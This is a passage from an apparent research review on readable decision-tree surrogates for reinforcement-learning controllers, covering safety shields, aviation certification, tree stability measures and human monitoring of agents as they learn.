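### Where the safety comes from

The three methods differ in what they require before learning starts:

| Method | Knowledge of the system | Controller available from the start | Kind of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield in Rieder and colleagues | Probability of every transition | None needed; the shield follows from the model | Stated limit on the risk of each action |
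| REVEL | Bounds on every possible next state | Written by hand and proved safe | Proof for a fixed number of steps |
| RL-AR | Estimated model | Predictive controller that uses the model | No failures in tests |

In all three, the safety of the first training episodes comes from what people knew before training began. A surrogate fitted to an untrained agent adds nothing to that knowledge. If the agent gives arbitrary doses, a faithful tree will too, so it will be no use as a replacement when the agent goes wrong. The surrogate is therefore least helpful at the start of training, when exploration is most dangerous.

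From the second round of training on, however, REVEL's simple controller is itself a surrogate, fitted to a policy that is still learning. It can overrule the network because a program has proved it safe, not because it resembles the network. A tree fitted to an insulin agent as it learns could overrule the agent in the same way if engineers had bounds on the patient's response and a way to verify the tree.

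A model fitted to recorded data, as in Hein and colleagues' method, can supply some of the missing knowledge, but it gives predictions rather than the worst-case bounds that REVEL needs.

### Learning in a simulator and learning in service

Nearly all the experiments with readable policies took place in simulators, where concurrent training is a way to develop a controller. At the end, engineers can *freeze* one version, so that it no longer learns, and test and verify it before it controls anything real. At this stage they could find faults like that of the tree that had learned to follow walls without looking for the goal.

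Freezing removes the danger of exploration, but the simulator may still be wrong. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) notes that researchers often train agents in simulation because exploration is unsafe, but that these agents may fail on the real system because its dynamics differ from the simulator's.

Engineers could close this gap by letting the controller keep learning after deployment, but then its exploration affects real people and machines. Tian and colleagues tested this approach by first training SAC, CPO and the agent with the safety editor in the estimated model, then letting them continue learning in the "actual" environment, which was another simulator with different parameters. The agents failed less often than they did without the earlier training. Each still had failures on every task, except that the agent with the safety editor had none in the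 simpler glucose task.

Learning in service can also make test results out of date, which does not happen with a frozen tree. If learning changes a threshold from 180 to 150 after a tree has passed its tests, those tests were run on a different controller. A shield avoids part of this problem because its proof covers every policy the agent might learn. However, the proof covers only the safety limit, and an agent could stay within that limit while its control of glucose steadily got worse.

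### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says it wants evidence, before an AI system enters service, that the system works safely within a declared range of conditions. This includes verification, robustness tests, control over which version is in use, and data checks. EASA adds that a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process that produced it. By that standard, engineers would have to explain how they trained even a readable tree.

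EASA expects operators to detect and manage declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. A frozen controller needs this monitoring too, so EASA's expectation does not imply that the controller may keep learning. EASA also lists sensitivity to model updates among the features that distinguish AI from conventional software. A controller that updates itself in flight would raise this difficulty continually, because version control and verification both require a version that stays the same long enough to examine.

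EASA's detailed guidance has only recently begun to cover reinforcement learning. Its March 2024 concept paper concentrated on supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and left reinforcement learning to a later edition. Even for supervised learning, EASA said it would at first accept no AI components at the two highest levels of criticality for aircraft equipment. In November 2025, it published a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications that respond to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the notice covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to come later. In June 2026, EASA proposed a new edition of the concept paper that addresses reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and opened it for ten weeks of comments.

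A frozen, readable controller might be easier to certify. According to the 2024 concept paper, some applicants are already moving towards knowledge-based methods because of aviation's high safety standards, and the new guidance is not aimed at rule-based algorithms that have already been certified. EASA had not yet defined where the boundary lies. A small tree trained by reinforcement learning could fall on either side, because it runs like ordinary rule-based software but is learned.

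The concept paper also separates explanations for people who develop, certify or investigate a system from explanations for those who operate it. The first group needs details of how the model works internally, while a pilot needs timely information relevant to the moment. A tree that changes during training could serve developers well. If it kept changing in service, an accident investigator would need a record of every version and when each was in control.

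## Measuring whether people can follow a controller that keeps changing

An investigator with a record of every version of a controller would still have to read them and work out how they differ. Researchers have several ways to measure how hard a single version is to read, but few to measure how hard it is to follow the changes between versions.

### Reading one action and reading the whole policy

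The simplest measures are a tree's depth and its number of nodes. Depth reflects how many tests a person must answer to find the action for one state, while the number of nodes reflects how much they must read to learn everything the controller might do. In a balanced tree with 64 leaves, the first task involves six tests and the second involves all 63. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes proxies that require no human readers, using the time a computer takes to calculate one action for the first task and the program's size in bytes for the second.

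These figures are comparable only if every policy is written in the same way. A machine-learning library can run a large network and a small one in almost the same time, because it processes many numbers at once. Kohler and colleagues therefore translate each policy into plain Python that carries out one operation after another. A linear policy for mountain car becomes three formulas, and the car takes the action with the highest score:

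```
push left:  0.969 × position - 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
coast:     -0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity - 0.630
push right: -0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054
```

At position −0.5 and velocity 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right.

Kohler and colleagues applied this method to about 40,000 policies, which they had distilled from trained networks into linear formulas, two kinds of trees and small networks. Before the translation, policies of the same kind got nearly the same scores whatever their size. Afterwards, larger policies scored worse, as they should. Trees were easier to read than networks when measured by calculation time, but some networks were easier when measured by program size. The kind of policy with the best trade-off between readability and return varied by task. It was a small network on Lunar Lander and a tree on Pong. None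 of the distilled policies solved the Atari game Seaquest, whose state has 180 variables.

The two measures leave out much of what makes a program hard for people. A computer multiplies 22.592 by 0.02 about as quickly as it checks whether the velocity is positive, but a person takes far longer to multiply. Neither measure accounts for whether a reader knows what the variables mean, so a test on a number from an autoencoder counts the same as a test on glucose. Kohler and colleagues checked that their scores agree with earlier user studies, but did not test the policies on people.

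### A study with human readers

Silva and colleagues gave 15 participants three cart-pole policies: a hardened tree, a hardened rule list and a neural network. For each policy, participants worked out what the controller would do in five states, then rated how readable and usable the policy was. They rated the tree and the list significantly better than the network, and finished significantly faster with them.

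The network was simplified so that people could do the calculation at all, with no activation functions and with weights reduced to two values. Participants who later saw the full network said they would have given up. The comparison therefore probably understates the advantage of trees over ordinary networks. However, Silva and colleagues report ratings and times, not how many predictions were right. Participants also had each policy in front of them and only had to trace it. They could trace a tree correctly without understanding why it works or noticing a fault in it. Nobody in the study had to read a second version of the same policy.

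### How far a tree can shrink

If small trees are easier to read, engineers need to know how much they can cut. Ringer and Tokic prune distilled trees and remeasure the return after each cut. Their most successful method counts how often the controller uses each node and tries removing the least used ones. It keeps a cut only if the return has not fallen too far since the previous step and remains above a fixed minimum. If removing a group of nodes fails this check, it splits the group in half and tries each half separately.

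On most tasks, the return fell slowly at first and then sharply once the tree became too small. Lunar Lander with continuous actions was less regular:

| Leaves | Average return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 |
| 654 | 219 |
| 126 | 164 |
| 116 | 138 |
| 32 | 206 |
| 29 | 185 |

A return of 200 counts as solving this task, so the tree with 32 leaves solved it, although several larger trees did not. The returns had standard deviations of about 90 to 165 points, so part of the recovery may be chance. Still, an engineer who stopped pruning at the first large drop in return would have kept a tree almost four times as large as necessary.

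Pruning by use can remove rarely used branches that matter for safety. An insulin controller might need its branch for severe low glucose only once in a thousand decisions. The check on the return protects that branch only if the emergency occurs in the test episodes.

Ringer and Tokic record every accepted cut and its effect on the return, so a reader can follow how the large tree became the small one. But they prune a policy that has stopped learning. If the agent were still training, an engineer would have to prune each new tree, and separate pruning runs could keep different branches.

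### Two versions with no test in common

Suppose engineers refit a small tree to an insulin agent twice, a short time apart, and get these two versions:

```
Version 1
Is glucose now above 180?
├─ no:  no insulin
└─ yes: Are more than 2 units of insulin still active?
        ├─ no:  1 unit
        └─ yes: no insulin

Version 2
Is average glucose over the last half hour above 175?
├─ no:  no insulin
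└─ yes: Was the last dose less than 2 hours ago?
        ├─ no:  1 unit
        └─ yes: no insulin
```

Current glucose and average glucose are closely correlated, as are the amount of active insulin and the time since the last dose. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions, the two glucose tests give different answers 20 times and the two insulin tests 20 times. The trees can then choose different doses in at most 40 decisions, so they agree at least 96% of the time. They also have the same depth, the same number of nodes and almost the same calculation time, so they differ very little on any measure described so far. But they have no tests in common, and a doctor who had learned the first tree would have to start again with the second.

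The doctor could not safely skip the second tree either, because the few cases where the two trees disagree may matter most. For example, the last six glucose readings might be 230, 215, 200, 185, 170 and 160, which average 193, with the last dose three hours ago. Version 2 would then give another unit even though glucose is falling fast, whereas Version 1 would give none.

*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) traces such changes to the fact that many different trees often predict almost equally well, which Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Surrogates vary in this way even when the policy stays the same. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) warns that methods with a random element can struggle to represent one policy consistently.

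Changes also cause problems for people who know a system only from experience. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers decide whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Its mistakes followed a pattern, such as always being wrong about blue squares, and workers earned more once they had learned it. Halfway through, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. When the improved AI made new kinds of mistakes, workers did worse than those whose AI had stayed the same, because they had to relearn when to trust it. When it made only the old kinds of mistakes, but fewer of them, they did better. The study tested a single update, while a surrogate might change hundreds of times in one training run.

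### Measuring and limiting structural change

To measure how much a tree has changed, Bertsimas and Digalakis describe each tree as a set of paths from the top to a leaf. A path p allows each feature j a range from $l_j^p$ to $u_j^p$ and ends in an action. For numerical features, the distance between two paths is

$$d(p,q)=\sum_j\frac{|u_j^p-u_j^q|+|l_j^p-l_j^q|}{2(u_j-l_j)}+\lambda\cdot[\text{actions differ}]$$

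where $u_j-l_j$ is the full range of the feature and λ is the penalty for different actions. A program pairs up the paths of the two trees so that the total distance is as small as possible, and divides the result by the largest distance that trees of this depth could have. The order of the tests makes no difference, so the measure ignores changes that merely rearrange a tree.

In one example from a study of decision-tree stability, a tree trained on half of a set of cancer patients' records differed by 11.21% from a tree trained on all of them. With a method designed to produce stable trees, the difference was 0.18%, because only one threshold changed. Across six medical datasets, choosing the most stable tree instead of the most accurate one improved stability by 38% and reduced predictive performance by 4.6%. The stable trees were also smaller on average.

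The percentage can be small even when two trees are very different. The two insulin trees have no test in common, but they differ by only about 7% if λ is 4, glucose ranges from 40 to 400, active insulin from 0 to 10 units, and the time since the last dose from 0 to 8 hours. Engineers should therefore compare the percentage with typical values for their own trees rather than read it as the share of the tree that has changed.

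Simmons, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees*, use a simpler count and include it in the training objective:

$$L=\text{errors}+\alpha\cdot\text{nodes}+\beta\cdot\text{new nodes}$$

If a node's test changes, that node and everything below it count as new, because a person has to check the whole branch again. At each node, the algorithm either keeps the old test or regrows the branch, whichever gives the lower total. With β at 1, replacing all five nodes of the first insulin tree adds as much to the total as five errors, so Version 2 would have to make at least six fewer errors than the first tree to replace it.

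On six classification datasets, this method was only a fraction of a percent less accurate than retraining from scratch, and its trees were more similar to their predecessors. Adjusting a tree step by step does not guarantee this similarity. A well-known incremental algorithm that Simmons and colleagues tested sometimes replaced the test at the top, which changed almost the entire tree.

If the tree were a surrogate for a learning agent, its errors would be disagreements with the current policy. A high β would keep the tree familiar, but real changes in the agent's behaviour could take longer to appear in it. *Stable Update of Regression Trees* (2024) aims instead to keep a tree's predictions close to those of the previous version. This would be riskier for monitoring, because the surrogate would understate any sudden change in the policy.

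Engineers can also keep the vocabulary of an explanation fixed while its content changes. *Tree of Concepts* (2026) does this for clinical predictions with a fixed set of concepts, so that an explanation means the same after each update. *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2022) uses one tree to describe an agent's entire training. For an agent in a maze, the tree divided the maze into 12 regions and the 750 training episodes into 10 periods, placing the boundaries where behaviour differed most. A reader can then compare how the agent moved between the same 12 regions early and late in training. But the method needs the complete training history to choose the regions, so it can be used only after training ends.

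In one version of the method in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026), fixed rules choose between skills, such as surfacing when a submarine's oxygen is low, and neural networks learn to carry out each skill. People need to read the rules only once, but everything that changes during training is in the networks, which people can't read.

### What to record at each checkpoint

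A *checkpoint* is a point in training at which engineers save a copy of the agent. Let $\pi_k$ be the agent at checkpoint k and $T_k$ the surrogate. A method that fits a surrogate during training should report at least four quantities each time:

- **Fidelity to the current agent:** the share of states visited by $\pi_k$ in which $T_k$ chooses the same action.
- **Return:** that of $T_k$, next to that of $\pi_k$.
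- **Lag:** the number of checkpoints between $\pi_k$ and the version of the agent that $T_k$ matches best on those same states.
- **Change in structure:** the share of nodes in $T_k$ that were not in $T_{k-1}$.

It also helps to record how often the agent's own choices changed since the last checkpoint. These invented figures for cart-pole illustrate how the quantities work together:

| Fidelity | Return (tree / agent) | Lag | New nodes | Agent's changed actions | Likely explanation |
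|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 480 / 490 | 0 | 10% | 3% | The tree is following the agent |
| 95% | 478 / 492 | 0 | 100% | 2% | The refit chose different tests for nearly the same policy |
| 82% | 310 / 495 | 4 | 0% | 15% | The tree is out of date |
| 82% | 300 / 495 | 0 | 20% | 15% | The tree is too small for the new policy |

Fidelity alone would not distinguish an outdated tree, which needs refitting, from one that is too small, which needs more leaves or better features. As with the logic programs, fitting a second tree at the same checkpoint would show how much of the structural change comes from the fitting alone.

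The return is the hardest of these to measure safely, because the surrogate has to control the system. In a simulator, this takes only computing time. With a real patient, engineers would have to estimate the return using a learned model, whose errors would affect the estimate.

A brief literature search found no study of a changing agent that reports all four measures (fidelity, lag, return and change in structure). Rusu and colleagues report the return of students that learned from a changing network, but not their fidelity. Veronese and colleagues report how often their rules reproduce the agent's actions and how much the rules change. Simmons and colleagues track accuracy, size and similarity to the previous tree over nine updates, but for classifiers. When the tree itself is the learning policy, as in SYMPOL, it has perfect fidelity and no lag, so only the return and the change in structure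 need measuring.

### People who watch or correct an agent as it learns

The same search found no study in which people monitored or corrected a neural agent during training by reading a surrogate for its policy, though two studies come close. The search was not exhaustive and may have missed work, for example in human-factors research.

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, had 50 people play a cooking game with an AI partner, for four rounds in each of two kitchens. The partner's policy was usually a small decision tree, similar to the control trees described earlier. There were five groups of ten:

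- One group could edit the tree between rounds.
- For another, reinforcement learning retrained the tree for five minutes between rounds, and the players then saw the result.
- A third group saw a tree that never changed.
- A fourth played with the same unchanging tree but did not see it.
- The last played with an unchanging neural network.

Seeing the unchanging tree gave no measurable advantage over not seeing it. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, scores improved significantly over the rounds only for the two groups whose tree changed, and players who could edit the tree did better than those who could only look at it. However, the neural network did better than the retrained tree in both kitchens.

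Of these groups, the one with the retrained tree came closest to following a changing controller. But no group played with a retrained tree without seeing it, so the improvement may have come from the retraining rather than from reading the tree. The starting trees had only two or three leaves, which makes them much easier to reread than most controllers. Paleja and colleagues measured players' scores and opinions, not whether they could tell what had changed.

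In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021), a person corrected an agent during training through a readable model of the reward. The person repeatedly compared two of the agent's recent episodes and chose the better one. From about 600 comparisons, which took roughly an hour, the algorithm built a tree that assigns a reward to each kind of situation. The agent learned from this tree while the tree was still growing.

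The timing of the feedback affected what the agent learned on Lunar Lander. When all the comparisons came from the first 100 episodes, the final tree rewarded the craft for being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent learned to crash. When the researchers spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the tree also penalised fast descents, and the agent landed softly.

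Bewley and Lecue also diagrammed every split and merger between versions of the tree for one run in a maze. One region split, merged and split again at a different threshold before its edges lined up with the food the agent was supposed to reach. With such a diagram, a reader could check only the parts of a tree that are new. But the person who gave the feedback judged episodes, and the experiment did not examine whether reading the tree would have revealed the missing speed test before the agent learned to crash.
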